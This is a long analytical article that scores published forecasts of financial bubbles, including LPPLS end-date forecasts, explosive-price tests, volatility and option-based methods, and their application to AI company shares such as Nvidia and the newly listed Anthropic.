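Outside the shared fall, the group had two successes, two failures and one score of 0. One success was for the Major Market Index, which tracks large US companies and usually moves with the other US indexes, so only the other success, for the network equipment maker F5 Networks, was clearly separate. The 60% window for F5 ran from 27 December 2010 to 9 March 2011, and its shares fell by about a fifth on 20 January after a disappointing sales forecast.

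Volume III therefore provides about as much evidence as a single forecast that many fast-rising assets would fall together in November 2010. This forecast was right, and it may have taken skill. But it had a 35% chance of being right by luck, so it is weak evidence, however many assets it covers.

The timing weakens the evidence further. Twenty-three of the 25 windows at the 90% level had opened by 10 November, so a fall that began that day would have been inside almost all of them. Some of the markets had started to fall before the group sealed its file. Five of the 13 successes in the shared fall had 60% windows that opened only after 13 November, by which time the correction had begun.

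Some of the scores are generous, too:

- **FTSE 100:** The London index had a 60% window from 27 November to 26 December and scored 1 on both hypotheses. It lost about 6% in November, then rose during most of that window and passed 6,000 on Christmas Eve, above its early November high.
- **Nasdaq-100:** This index of large technology companies also scored 1 on both. It fell by about 5% in mid-November and reached a new high in December.
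- **Silver:** The 60% window for silver in Swiss francs was 13 to 18 November. The price was more than 50% higher by late April 2011, yet the forecast got a 0 for H2 instead of −1.

A fall of 5% or 6% is ordinary for a share index. Under the previous section's rule, which requires a 20% fall within 60 trading days, neither index's fall would have counted as the end of a bubble. The group may have been judging whether growth slowed, but readers can't tell from the scores alone.

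The group also changed its method between volumes by shortening the sub-periods, altering their spacing and adding the bubble index to its measures of success. These changes may all be improvements, but they make it harder to treat the three volumes as one test. The group had itself criticised back-tests because researchers keep adjusting their methods.

The group had planned a new set of forecasts every six months, but there seems to have been no fourth volume. The only published assessments of the three volumes seem to be the group's own.

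### Shanghai in 2015

The Observatory later switched to publishing its diagnoses openly. *Real-Time Prediction and Post-Mortem Analysis of the Shanghai 2015 Stock Market Bubble*, by Sornette, Demos and colleagues, assesses a warning about Chinese shares that the Observatory had posted on its website as the bubble developed.

*Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) reports that the Shanghai index rose 60% and the Shenzhen index 122% between the end of 2014 and 12 June 2015, while the Chinese economy was slowing. The Shanghai index then fell 43% by 26 August.

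This is good evidence for H1, since the diagnosis was public before a crash that few people would dispute. It would be better evidence if someone other than Sornette and colleagues had judged the diagnosis. Their paper also introduced two new indicators, so only part of its analysis shows what the public could have seen at the time.

Shu and Zhu report that the LPPLS model could predict the date of the peak as early as two months beforehand. They ran this back-test four years after the crash, when they already knew which market to study and when the boom had ended. It shows that the curve fits this bubble well, but it is not an advance forecast.

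### Other dated forecasts

Other researchers have used log-periodic models to publish end dates, with mixed results. In a paper dated 2010, Akaev, Fomin and colleagues forecast that a gold bubble would burst between June and August 2011. Gold peaked at about $1,900 an ounce in the first week of September, a few days after the window closed, and lost more than 40% over the next four years. Strictly, the forecast missed, but it was made months ahead and is one of the most accurate on record.

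*Negative oil price bubble is likely to burst in March* (January 2016) applied the same idea to a falling price, forecasting that the collapse in oil prices would end between March and May 2016. Brent crude hit its low on 20 January, about six weeks before that period began, and had risen by more than a third by the start of March.

These two forecasts show why a fair record must include every forecast, not just the famous ones. Nobody kept a sealed list of all the log-periodic forecasts researchers made in those years, so it is impossible to know how many others missed by more.

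### The Dallas Fed's housing warning

Explosive-price tests have a much shorter record of advance warnings. In March 2022, five economists, including Peter Phillips and Shuping Shi, who helped design the PSY test, warned on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that a US housing bubble might be "brewing". They found that inflation-adjusted house prices, and prices relative to rents, had been growing explosively. They gave no end date and did not expect a correction to do as much damage as the one that began in 2007.

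House prices rose a little further, peaked in June 2022 and fell about 5% by January 2023. By then, the interest rate on a typical new mortgage had risen from under 5% to more than 6%, after briefly passing 7%. Prices still recovered and set a new record within months. Adjusted for inflation, they were roughly the same in mid-2025 as at the time of the warning.

Three years without a real gain after a period of explosive growth would look like a false alarm to an investor who had expected a crash, but they are also consistent with a bubble that deflated slowly. The case doesn't settle the question because the economists had not said what outcome would prove them wrong. They were right on the narrower point that the explosive growth would end, which it did within a few months.

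### The record on end dates

Most of the dated windows can't be pooled, because they concern the same event or the group calculated them afterwards. Six are reasonably separate: the four in Volume I, the Nasdaq window in Volume II and the 2009 Shanghai window. The table shows whether each window contained the peak before a fall of at least 10%.

| Forecast | 60% window | Widest window |
|---|---|---|
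| Brazilian shares, 2009 | No | No |
| Euro corporate bonds, 2009 | No such fall | No such fall |
| Gold, 2009 | Yes | Yes |
| Cotton, 2009 | Yes | Yes |
| Nasdaq, 2010 | No | No |
| Shanghai, 2009 | No | Yes |

Two of the six 60% windows were right, when three or four would be expected if the stated chance were accurate. This could easily be bad luck. The widest windows are stronger evidence. The group gave five of them a 90% chance and the Shanghai one 80%, but only three of the six were right. If those figures were accurate, the chance of three or fewer being right would be about 2%. The windows were probably too narrow, as Brée and colleagues had argued from simulations.

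Under H2, the forecasts need only be better than chance, which is an easier standard. If falls of 10% begin twice a year in the five volatile assets and never in the bonds, random windows as wide as the group's 60% windows would be right 1.2 times on average, and at least twice about a third of the time. The group's two successes are therefore no evidence of skill, though six windows are too few to rule it out.

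The strongest evidence for H2 comes from two forecasts outside the table, the US housing forecast and the gold forecast that missed by days. Both concerned large bubbles, which suggests that the model may date large bubbles better than small ones. But two forecasts are a small sample, and in both cases researchers chose which forecasts to publicise.

### The record on diagnosis

H1 has done better. The group warned of bubbles in US housing, oil and Chinese shares (three times), and prices fell by at least 20% after each warning. Oil, and Chinese shares in 2007 and 2015, fell by more than 40%. Greenwood and colleagues found that about half of industries with very large run-ups avoided a crash, so picking fast-rising assets at random would not often produce five falls out of five.

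The sealed forecasts are less impressive. Gold, the Nasdaq and the FTSE 100 all soon rose above the peaks that the group had treated as the ends of bubbles, and the bonds barely fell. Most of these diagnoses look doubtful if a bubble is a price above fundamental value. The group defines a bubble only as a period of accelerating growth, which makes nearly all of them correct, but a correct diagnosis is then little help in judging whether to expect a serious fall.

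None of the volumes reports what happened to the assets that the group did not flag. The group scanned thousands of price series each week and flagged between four and 27 at a time. If most of the others also fell in November 2010, the alarms carried no information. Anyone who could reconstruct the list of scanned assets could still compare the flagged assets with the rest, because the prices are public and the group fixed its choices in advance.

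## What the diagnostics have said about AI shares

Researchers have published several dated statements about AI shares since the start of 2025, and some are now old enough to check. Only the finance researcher Klaus Grobys gave dates for the end of the boom, so his forecast is the only one that tests H2. The other statements concern H1, whether a bubble was under way. Sornette's group does not seem to have published an LPPLS forecast for AI shares in 2026. The September 2026 reading of the *Economist* index and Lamont's 70% from November are too recent to score.

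### Seven end dates

Grobys (2025), in *Magnificent 7*, fitted the LPPLS model to the daily share prices of the Magnificent Seven from 13 May 2016 to 17 January 2025. The paper, submitted to a journal on 1 February 2025, forecast "regime changes" between February and June, with a separate critical time for each company. Four of the seven companies passed his check for a statistically significant LPPLS pattern.

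The table compares each forecast with the share's highest close before its low in April 2025.

| Company | Passed the check | Forecast end | Actual peak | Fall from peak to low | Back above the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | 14 Feb 2025 | 4 Feb 2025 | 29% | Aug 2025 |
| Amazon | Yes | 9 June 2025 | 4 Feb 2025 | 31% | Oct 2025 |
| Apple | Yes | 15 May 2025 | 26 Dec 2024 | 33% | Oct 2025 |
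| Microsoft | Yes | 6 June 2025 | 5 July 2024 | 24% | June 2025 |
| Meta | No | 11 Feb 2025 | 14 Feb 2025 | 34% | June 2025 |
| Nvidia | No | 5 June 2025 | 6 Jan 2025 | 37% | June 2025 |
| Tesla | No | 6 June 2025 | 17 Dec 2024 | 54% | Dec 2025 |

The predicted date for Alphabet was ten days late, and the one for Meta was three days early. The other five were between four and eleven months late. Four of the companies had peaked before Grobys's data ended.

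The LPPLS model allows a crash before the critical time, as Grobys points out, so a late date is not in itself a failure. But the model also requires the price to start behaving differently by that time, and no such change occurred in May or June. Microsoft closed at a record on 5 June, the day before its bubble was forecast to end. All five shares with forecast dates in May or June finished 2025 higher than on those dates.

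Grobys counts the forecast as a success because the seven shares fell by between 15% and 45% from 31 January to their lows in early April. He stopped measuring on 13 April, when he received the journal's first decision on the paper. By December, the Nasdaq-100 was 65% above its April low, according to The Edge Singapore's *babble about looming ai bubble*.

The fall also had an obvious cause outside the model. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from most countries, and the S&P 500 lost 12% in the next four trading days. When he paused most of the tariffs on 9 April, the index rose 9.5% in a day. Alphabet's fall supports the forecast best, because its shares had already lost about 23% before the announcement.

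Grobys treats government policy as an external shock that the model leaves out. He also blames external events for the errors in two earlier back-tests. One used data up to the end of 2007 and predicted that the US share boom would end in August 2011, almost three years after the crash of October 2008. The other predicted that gold would crash in March 2007, more than four years before it peaked. If external events can excuse these errors, a fall triggered by an external event should not count as a successful prediction.

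The LPPLS check also did not pick out the shares that would fall most. From 31 January, the starting date Grobys uses, shares in the four companies that passed the check fell by 25% on average, and shares in the three that failed it fell by 31%. All seven fell in the same few weeks, so the seven forecasts provide little more evidence than one would.

Grobys also infers that trouble spread from the seven companies to the rest of the market, because the S&P 500 fell 17.5%, nearly twice the 9.4% that the seven could have caused by themselves. But tariffs would push down most shares at once, even if no trouble had spread.

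Grobys lists three forms that a critical time can take: even faster growth, a crash, or increasingly violent swings. Almost anything except calm growth would fit one of them, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a wrong forecast. The journal's records show when the manuscript arrived but not what it contained, and Grobys revised it after April, so the paper is weaker evidence than a sealed forecast.

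The companies' combined value has since risen from $17.8 trillion in mid-January 2025 to about $20.5 trillion in March 2026, judging by the figures that Sarkar and Wells list. By 5 June 2026 it was $23.8 trillion, according to mantabye's blog post *The Mag 7 Turns to the Dynamic Duo* (2026). Alphabet, whose forecast end was among the earliest, had gained about 55% by March 2026, the most of any of the companies. Microsoft had lost about 6%, and Amazon was unchanged.

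### Fits that barely accelerate

Even if the dates had been closer, they would deserve little confidence. Growth in an LPPLS bubble must speed up, and the exponent $m$ sets how sharply. Between the first and last day of Grobys's data, the daily growth rate of the fitted trend rose about eightfold for Alphabet, but only 5% for Apple ($m = 0.984$) and 0.03% for Microsoft ($m = 0.9999$).

The trend fitted to Microsoft's shares is therefore steady growth of about 0.08% a day, which gives almost no indication of when the growth will end. Grobys himself warns that exponents near the limits can produce "near-linear trends masquerading as bubbles".

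He allowed any exponent $m$ between 0 and 1 and any positive oscillation frequency $\omega$. Under the usual limits of 0.1 to 0.9 for $m$ and 6 to 13 for $\omega$, all four companies that passed his check would have failed. Alphabet's exponent of 0.56 is within the limits, but its frequency of 4.1 is too low. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft are outside both limits, though Apple's frequency of 5.9 is only slightly too low.

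The fitted price for Amazon at its critical time is $193, 19% below the $238 at which the shares closed on 31 January. A curve that ends well below the current price poorly describes a bubble approaching its peak.

The date forecast for Meta was the most accurate of the seven, but its fit is the least believable. The exponent is 0.0001, and the fitted price at the critical time has about 2,300 digits. Meta also failed the significance check, so Grobys did not count it among his four bubbles.

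### Dates at the edge of the search

Grobys tested how stable the dates were by refitting the model 20 times for each company, each time removing another 20 days from the start of the data. He concludes that the dates remained relatively stable for the four companies that passed his check.

Eighteen of Amazon's 20 refits put the end exactly 121 trading days after the last price. The search probably extended only 121 days ahead, with the best fit at or beyond that limit, because an unconstrained estimate would not land on the same whole number 18 times. Alphabet's refits show the same pattern, with 15 of 20 at either 21 or 71 days. Since 21, 71 and 121 are 50 days apart, Grobys may have run the search with several different limits.

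The published dates may have the same problem. Those for Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla all fall between 5 and 9 June, 99 to 101 trading days after the data ended. The search settings could explain why the dates are so close, at least for Amazon and Microsoft, though Grobys takes the closeness of the Amazon, Apple and Microsoft dates as a sign that the companies could collapse together.

Amazon's results also seem to contain a labelling error. The fit to all 2,183 days and the first refit, to 2,163 days, have identical values for all seven parameters, to four decimal places. If the published fit used 2,163 days, the forecast end for Amazon should be in mid-July instead of on 9 June.

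Grobys did not publish windows with stated probabilities, but his refits allow a rough estimate of them. For each company, a bell curve with the refits' average and standard deviation gives a 90% window.

| Company | Rough 90% window in 2025 | Contains the peak? | Contains the April low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 20 February to 29 May | No | Yes |
| Amazon | 8 to 21 July | No | No |
| Apple | Late January to early June | No | Yes |
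| Microsoft | Mid-February to mid-August | No | Yes |

None of the four windows contains the peak, which the critical time is meant to date. Amazon's window is by far the narrowest, but only because so many of its refits stopped at the same limit.

The significance check adds little. It is a unit-root test on the residuals, and Grobys later found that this test passes random prices more than 80% of the time. Four companies passed, with scores between −3.44 and −4.13 against a published cutoff of −3.43. Apple, at −3.44, passed by 0.01. None reached the cutoff of −5.24 that Grobys later calculated for monthly S&P 500 prices, although the right cutoff for these shares could be different. Removing the first 20 days of Amazon's data moved its score from −4.05 to −2.84, which fails.

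### The BIS alarm of December 2025

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, issued a more cautious warning on 8 December 2025. Three of its economists ran the PSY test on the S&P 500 and the price of gold. They reported in *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025) that both had "entered explosive territory in recent months". It was the first time in at least 50 years that the two had been explosive at the same time.

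The economists wrote that the test "provides no information on when bubbles may burst", and that people who buy during a bubble can still profit if prices keep rising. They also agreed with Fama that there is no reliable evidence that falls after a strong rise are predictable. But they reported that high values of the test statistic were typically followed by negative or subdued returns. This is the closest they came to a forecast, and they gave no number or time limit for it.

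The S&P 500 closed at about 6,847 on the day of the alarm and at 7,297 on 4 December 2026, a gain of 6.6%. That is slightly below the index's average of 7.5% a year since 1957, before dividends, so the gain could fairly be called either "subdued" or ordinary.

An investor who sold on the alarm would have missed a gain of about 15% in the Nasdaq-100 by 5 June 2026, according to figures in mantabye's post. The Nasdaq Composite, which usually moves closely with the Nasdaq-100, was only about 3% above its December 2025 level on 4 December 2026, so most of that gain appears to have been lost.

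Gold looked much more like a bubble. It set new highs in January 2026 and then fell abruptly at the end of the month, according to BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026). The fall coincided with news about who would next lead the Federal Reserve, but the paper found it hard to explain by broader changes in fundamentals. It attributed much of the fall to forced selling by investors who had borrowed to buy. Precious metals still gained over the period from late November to 5 March, so selling gold on the alarm was not clearly profitable either.

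There was also a little direct evidence of overpricing in gold, similar to Thaler's CUBA example. From early 2025, gold exchange-traded funds sold for more than the gold they held, because small investors were buying faster than the funds could issue shares. The premium was less than 1% of the funds' value, compared with 70% for CUBA, and it shrank quickly once gold fell.

The largest falls that winter were in assets that the December analysis did not cover. Silver fell by about 30% in one day in late January, after doubling in 2025 and rising by another 50% in January. Bitcoin fell by about half from its 2025 high. Shares in software companies fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026 because investors feared that AI would disrupt the companies' business. The economists published test results for only two assets, so their analysis doesn't show whether an alarm would have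 distinguished the assets that fell from the rest of the market.

Big technology companies' shares became cheaper relative to profits over the same months, while their earnings remained strong. The wider market's price-earnings ratio stayed high and approached its dot-com level. If AI shares were overpriced in December 2025, some of the overpricing may have disappeared without a crash.

### Which AI companies the explosive-price tests flagged

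Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, ran explosive-price tests on the Nasdaq and the Magnificent Seven. For the period from December 2022 to January 2025, they found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in all seven companies except Apple.

They describe growth in Nvidia and Tesla from 2017 to 2021 as "mildly explosive", meaning that the coefficient $\delta$ was clearly above 1. For the AI years, they found only growth that is hard to distinguish from a random walk.

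The bubbles were still running when the data ended, so the falls of spring 2025 are a rough test of the alarms. Every share recovered by the end of the year, and only Tesla fell by at least 40%, the threshold Greenwood and colleagues set for a crash. Apple, the only company without an alarm, fell by 33%, while Microsoft, which had one, fell by 24%. Basele and colleagues did not forecast a crash, but their alarms would not have helped an investor choose which shares to sell.

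Sarkar and Wells published dates for twelve companies in May 2026, using their test with separate thresholds for the start and the collapse. These are the clearest episodes:

| Company | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| TSMC (Taiwanese chipmaker) | September 2025 | Still running |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | Still running |
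| Micron (US memory-chip maker) | October 2025 | Still running |

They also found shorter episodes for Meta, ASML, the chip designer Broadcom and the software company Palantir. They found no sustained bubble in Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, and none in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026.

These dates are retrospective, because Sarkar and Wells chose the companies and sample periods after seeing the booms and confirm a start only after two months above the threshold. Elsewhere in the paper, they date Nvidia's bubble from January to August 2024. January would fit the date when the start was confirmed, but August would not fit the date when the end was confirmed, because confirming an end also takes time.

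They find the Nvidia dates convincing because the start coincides with a surprisingly good earnings report in November 2023, and the end comes just after an August 2024 report that led investors to raise their expectations more slowly. But a good earnings report raises fundamental value, so this timing supports an ordinary revaluation at least as well as it supports a bubble.

The end of an episode does not mean that the price has crashed or is about to. Nvidia closed at about $147 in November 2024, two months after its bubble had supposedly ended and above any close during it. Tesla's shares also reached new highs later in 2021. In both cases, the end date marked a pause in the price's acceleration.

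The current signals for Alphabet and TSMC are stronger than those for other companies, according to the paper's abstract. But for most of the twelve companies, the 95% confidence interval for $\delta$ includes 1, the value for a random walk. Only Micron's interval is entirely above 1, making it the one clear case of explosive growth in the AI years by this stricter measure.

### Why tests from the same family disagree

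These studies all look for a coefficient above 1, yet they reach different conclusions about the same prices.

| Study | Nasdaq index | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Bubble from December 2022 to January 2025 | Bubble over the same period |
| Chen and colleagues, before their correction | No bubble from 2020 to 2025 | Explosive from January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Sarkar and Wells | No bubble from 2020 to 2026 | Bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 |

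Studies still disagree about Nvidia. *From Innovation to Speculation*, a 2026 follow-up by Basele and colleagues, reports clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. By then, Sarkar and Wells had dated the end of Nvidia's bubble to 2024, and Chen and colleagues had found that revenue and research spending could explain its explosive price.

One reason for the differences is that an index averages many companies, so one company's share price can be explosive when the index is not. If a share with a weight of 5% triples while the rest of the index rises by 10%, the whole index rises by only about 20%.

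This does not explain why Basele and colleagues found a bubble in the Nasdaq itself when Chen and colleagues, also using the PSY test, did not. Chen and colleagues used 611 months of inflation-adjusted log prices, starting in January 1975. Over such a long history, the AI years do not look like accelerating growth. The Nasdaq Composite's annual gains fell from 43% in 2023 to 29% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, whereas in the dot-com boom they rose from 40% in 1998 to 86% in 1999. A bubble signal for 2023 and 2024 has to come from shorter stretches of data, where the fast recovery from the 2022 slump can look explosive.

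Using the PSY test, the BIS found the S&P 500 explosive in late 2025, while Chen and colleagues found no explosive behaviour in the Nasdaq up to December 2025, even though the Nasdaq has a larger share of AI companies. The difference probably comes more from the samples and the way of measuring the price than from the choice of companies.

The frequency of the price data can also affect the results, as Monschang and Wilfling found for the Nasdaq. Sarkar and Wells used daily prices and needed the two-month rule to remove alarms that lasted only a few days.

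Sarkar and Wells attribute most of the 2011 test's bubble signals to its assumption that volatility is constant. For 2022 to 2026, that test flagged 11 of their 12 companies, while their own flagged six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. For 2018 to 2020, the 2011 test flagged ten of the 11 companies with enough data, and theirs flagged only Tesla. They consider it implausible that nearly every company was in a bubble in both periods.

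The new test's higher threshold explains the difference at least as well. The 2011 cutoff is barely above zero, so that test flags almost any share whose estimated $\delta$ is above 1. From 2022 to 2026, the estimate was above 1 for every company except Tesla, and the 2011 test flagged exactly those 11. The higher threshold removes the weakest cases regardless of what happened to volatility.

A stricter threshold is sensible, but it does not show which companies were really in a bubble. Flagging six companies instead of 11 does not make a test more accurate, and nobody has an independent list of true bubbles to check either result against.

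### A framework without estimates

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, published by Wang and Chen in May 2026, combines several kinds of diagnostic. However, Wang and Chen did not run any of them, and they state that their paper "does not invent empirical results". Their conclusion that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics" is a judgment based on other people's evidence, and it can't be scored like the other statements because it gives no probability or date.

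A proposed research design has five parts: measure how exposed each company is to AI, estimate its fundamental value, test its price for explosive growth and LPPLS patterns, measure hype and share issuance, and check whether the spending on data centers can pay for itself. The results would place each part of the AI industry in one of four categories, from "buildout" to "fragile bubble". The design does not set numerical boundaries between the categories, so two analysts with the same results could choose different ones.

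The check on spending is the easiest to try. In Wang and Chen's formula, the investment pays for itself if

$$\text{AI revenue} \ge \frac{\text{capital spending}}{L} + \text{running costs} + rK$$

where $L$ is the useful life of the equipment in years, $K$ is the capital invested and $r$ is the return that investors require. Take the $765 billion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend in 2026, and assume a required return of 10%. If the equipment lasts five years, that one year of spending needs revenue of about $230 billion a year, before running costs ($153 billion for wear and $77 billion for the return). If it lasts three years, it needs about $330 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in early December 2026. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the comparison shows only the scale of what is needed.

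Wang and Chen also list testable hypotheses, including that bubble signals will be weaker in profitable companies that supply AI infrastructure than in private AI companies, application software and speculative data centers. The evidence from listed companies is mixed. Sarkar and Wells found bubble signals in five of the six chip and infrastructure companies in their sample, compared with one of the six large technology companies. But they did not adjust for revenue, and when Chen and colleagues adjusted for Nvidia's revenue, the signal disappeared.

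Nobody has run the comparison that Wang and Chen most want, because private AI companies have no daily share price to test.

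## AI firms with short price histories or none

Anthropic had no daily share price until it listed on 19 November 2026, after raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). By 4 December, it had 11 closing prices. Most of the diagnostics need far more, so anyone testing Anthropic has to wait or find a substitute for the missing prices.

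### What 11 closing prices rule out

In the last round of their experiment, Sornette and colleagues fitted the seven-parameter LPPLS formula to periods of 91 to 1,092 calendar days. Anthropic will have 91 days of price history on 18 February 2027, with about 61 closing prices. Only one period will then be long enough to fit, whereas the group normally estimates end dates from hundreds of them. If the formula were fitted to only 11 prices, its seven parameters would let it follow almost any path closely.

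With 11 prices, the PSY test's usual rule sets a minimum window of six prices, so the regression would have to estimate a constant and a slope from five price changes. After a year of about 252 daily prices, the minimum window will be about 31 prices, or six weeks of trading. Sarkar and Wells's test counts a bubble as started only after two months above the threshold, so it could not confirm a bubble in Anthropic before late January 2027.

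The count of past run-ups requires the longest price history. Greenwood and colleagues' screen uses two-year and five-year returns, so a company that listed in November 2026 could not meet it on its own until November 2031.

### Why minute-by-minute prices do not fill the gap

Anthropic's first 11 trading days contain about 4,100 one-minute prices. These add almost nothing to an estimate of its growth, because the average growth rate over a period depends only on the first and last prices and the time between them.

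Over a short span, a bubble is also hard to distinguish from ordinary price swings. Suppose that half of a share's price is a bubble growing by 5.8% a month, as in the Blanchard and Watson example, and that the share typically moves 5% a day. Daily moves of that size are plausible for a new AI listing. Anthropic rose 10.98% on 27 November and 15.86% on the next trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Over ten trading days, the bubble would raise the price by about 1.4%, while ordinary swings would typically move it by 16%. Over a year, the bubble would add 48%, and a typical swing would be 79%. If the share stayed this volatile, the bubble's growth would not exceed a typical swing for nearly three years.

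Frequent prices help to measure volatility because each price change is a new observation of how much the price moves. If volatility is constant, the relative error in a variance estimate is about $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of price changes. The error is about 45% with ten daily changes and about 2% with 4,100 one-minute changes. A bubble test based on volatility could therefore work within days of a listing.

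### A volatility test on LinkedIn's first four days

Jarrow, Kchia and Protter (2011), in *Is There a Bubble in LinkedIn's Stock Price?*, ran such a test on LinkedIn, which had listed on 19 May 2011. They used 1,535 one-minute prices from its first four trading days and published their result within two weeks of the listing.

They assume that a share's volatility depends only on its price. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the volatility in dollars when the price is $x$, and $a$ any positive starting price. The test depends on the size of this integral:

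$$I(a) = \int_a^{\infty} \frac{x}{\sigma^2(x)}\,dx$$

The share has a bubble if the integral is finite but not if it is infinite. If $\sigma(x)$ grows in proportion to $x^\alpha$, the integral is finite when $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha = 1$, a share that typically moves 3% a day at $50 also moves 3% a day at $500, and there is no bubble. With a higher $\alpha$, percentage volatility rises with the price.

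To see why this implies a bubble, suppose a share costs $100 and its volatility is proportional to its price ($\alpha = 2$), at 100% a year when the price is $100 and 200% when it is $200. Suppose also that there is no interest and every small price move is a fair bet. The expected price after one year is only about $68. The other $32 comes from rare, enormous spikes that are mostly over before the year ends. Buyers pay that $32 for the chance to sell during a spike, which matches the definition of a bubble as a price that depends on resale.

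Jarrow and colleagues estimated the volatility at seven price levels, then dropped the top two because LinkedIn had hardly traded at those prices. These are the estimates for the other five, with volatility also expressed as a percentage of the price. The time unit is the four-day sample.

| Price level | One-minute prices nearby | Volatility in dollars | Volatility as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
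| $84.67 | 414 | 19.0 | 22% |
| $91.51 | 497 | 24.0 | 26% |
| $98.36 | 348 | 22.5 | 23% |
| $105.22 | 252 | 37.9 | 36% |
| $112.07 | 21 | 86.2 | 77% |

The integral runs to infinity, but LinkedIn had never traded above about $123, so they had to extrapolate. They considered smooth curves that pass exactly through the estimates of $1/\sigma^2(x)$ and then fade towards zero at different speeds, and chose the speed that best matched a curve drawn between the estimates over the top third of the price range. This gave an $\alpha$ of 5.21, or 4.43 without the $112.07 level, which rests on only 21 prices. Both are far above 1, and they concluded that there was "no doubt" about the bubble.

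The data are much less decisive. The three lowest levels hold 82% of the prices, and percentage volatility is almost flat across them. A straight-line fit between the first and third levels gives an $\alpha$ of about 1.1, barely above the no-bubble value. The conclusion therefore depends on the two highest levels and on how the curve continues beyond them. If volatility rose steeply up to $200 and then stayed proportional to the price, the data from the first four days would have been the same, but LinkedIn would have had no bubble.

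The assumption that volatility depends only on price is also doubtful. *Deep Learning for Asset Bubbles Detection* (2020) calls it "unrealistic". LinkedIn reached its highest price on its first day, when new listings tend to be most volatile, so the test may have wrongly attributed first-day volatility to the high price.

LinkedIn's shares closed their first day of trading at $94.25, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *LinkedIn shares were a bubble* (Baldwin, 2011) reported that on 1 June, after nine trading days, they were still more than 70% above the offer price of $45. A price target cited in *Analysts Linked In With Bankers* (Winkler, 2011) implies that they traded at about $86 in late June. They ended 2011 at about $63, a third below the first close, but were at about $115 a year later, and Microsoft paid $196 a share in 2016. The warning was useful to anyone who planned to sell within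 a few months, but somebody who bought at the first close and held until Microsoft's purchase doubled their money.

The test does not predict when a bubble will end, so it addresses only H1. Its record on H1 is short. According to TechNewsLit, Jarrow and colleagues had earlier back-tested the method on four internet shares from the dot-com years and found bubbles in Lastminute.com and Infospace, but not in all four.

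Even a correct result would not confirm the finding of an explosive-price test. *Asset price bubbles under model uncertainty and short-sale constraints* (2025) points out that this kind of bubble cannot arise in models where time moves in steps, such as those behind the explosive-price tests. It exists only if trading is continuous, so an analyst with one-minute prices has to infer it from assumptions about how prices move between observations.

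Anyone could now run the LinkedIn test on Anthropic, with more than twice as many prices. But Anthropic's shares rose almost every day between 25 November and 4 December, so higher prices generally came later, and the test could not separate the effect of price on volatility from the effect of time.

### Bubble estimates from option prices

Options can help detect a bubble after a single day of trading. A *call* is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, and a *put* is the right to sell it at the strike. *Testing for Asset Price Bubbles using Options Data* (Fusari, Jarrow and Lamichhane, 2020) uses the difference between them to test for a bubble. A put can never pay more than its strike, so nobody can hope to resell it at an ever higher price, and its price contains no bubble. A call's payoff has no such limit, so its price includes part of any bubble in the share.

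They estimate the bubble in three steps:

1. Choose a model of the share price, with random volatility and sudden jumps, that allows for a bubble but does not require one.
2. Fit the model to the day's put prices. If it fits them badly, the analyst knows that the model is wrong before looking for a bubble.
3. Use the fitted model to price the calls. If the calls cost more in the market than in the model, the difference is the estimated bubble.

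The estimate is a lower bound, because a call option's price includes only the part of the bubble that traders expect to disappear before the option expires. Fusari and colleagues used options with 7 to 50 days left. For the video game retailer GameStop in late January 2021, they found a bubble of just over 1.5% of the share price. In simulations based on GameStop's options, the bubble over a one-year horizon was between 20% and 100% of the price, so the 1.5% estimate is a poor guide to the bubble's full size.

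They applied the method to two technology companies and two indexes from 2014 to 2018. They counted a bubble as significant if it exceeded 1.65 standard deviations of the noise, estimated from the previous 180 trading days. The estimated bubble passed this threshold on 8.0% of days for Amazon, 5.5% for Facebook, 3.4% for the Nasdaq-100 and 0.4% for the S&P 500. If the noise follows a bell curve, it would exceed the threshold on about 5% of days even without a bubble, so the Facebook figure is close to what chance alone would produce. The clustering of significant days in periods such as early 2016 is stronger evidence, although errors in the model could also persist for weeks.

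The method found few significant bubbles in Amazon between early 2016 and late 2017, even though the shares more than doubled, so it did not simply flag fast rises. For the dot-com boom, it found a bubble in the Nasdaq-100 from March 2000, the month of the peak, until the end of 2001. An investor who sold when it first detected that bubble would have done much better than one who followed the 2011 explosive-price test, which signaled a bubble from 1995.

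Jarrow and Kwok (2021), in *Inferring financial bubbles from option data*, estimate the size of a bubble without choosing a price model. They assume only that nobody can make a riskless profit by trading options against each other. Because options trade at a limited range of strikes, they can estimate only a range for the bubble's size, which they did for the S&P 500.

#### Nvidia's option prices before the AI boom

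For an AI share, the available estimates come from Biagini, Gonon and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting asset price bubbles using deep learning*. They trained a neural network on call prices for 50,000 simulated shares, half of which had a bubble, and then gave it real call prices. The network returned these probabilities of a bubble in Nvidia:

| Date | Probability of a bubble |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | 1.5% |
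| January 2018 | 71.2% |
| January 2019 | 19.8% |
| July 2020 | 98.9% |
| January and July 2021 | 99.5% |
| Shortly before the November 2021 peak | 95.2% |
| After the fall had begun | 44.3% |

An investor who sold Nvidia at the 98.9% reading in July 2020 could never have bought it back at a lower price. The stock fell by about two thirds between November 2021 and October 2022, but its low that October was still above its July 2020 price, so the fall should not count as a success for the reading.

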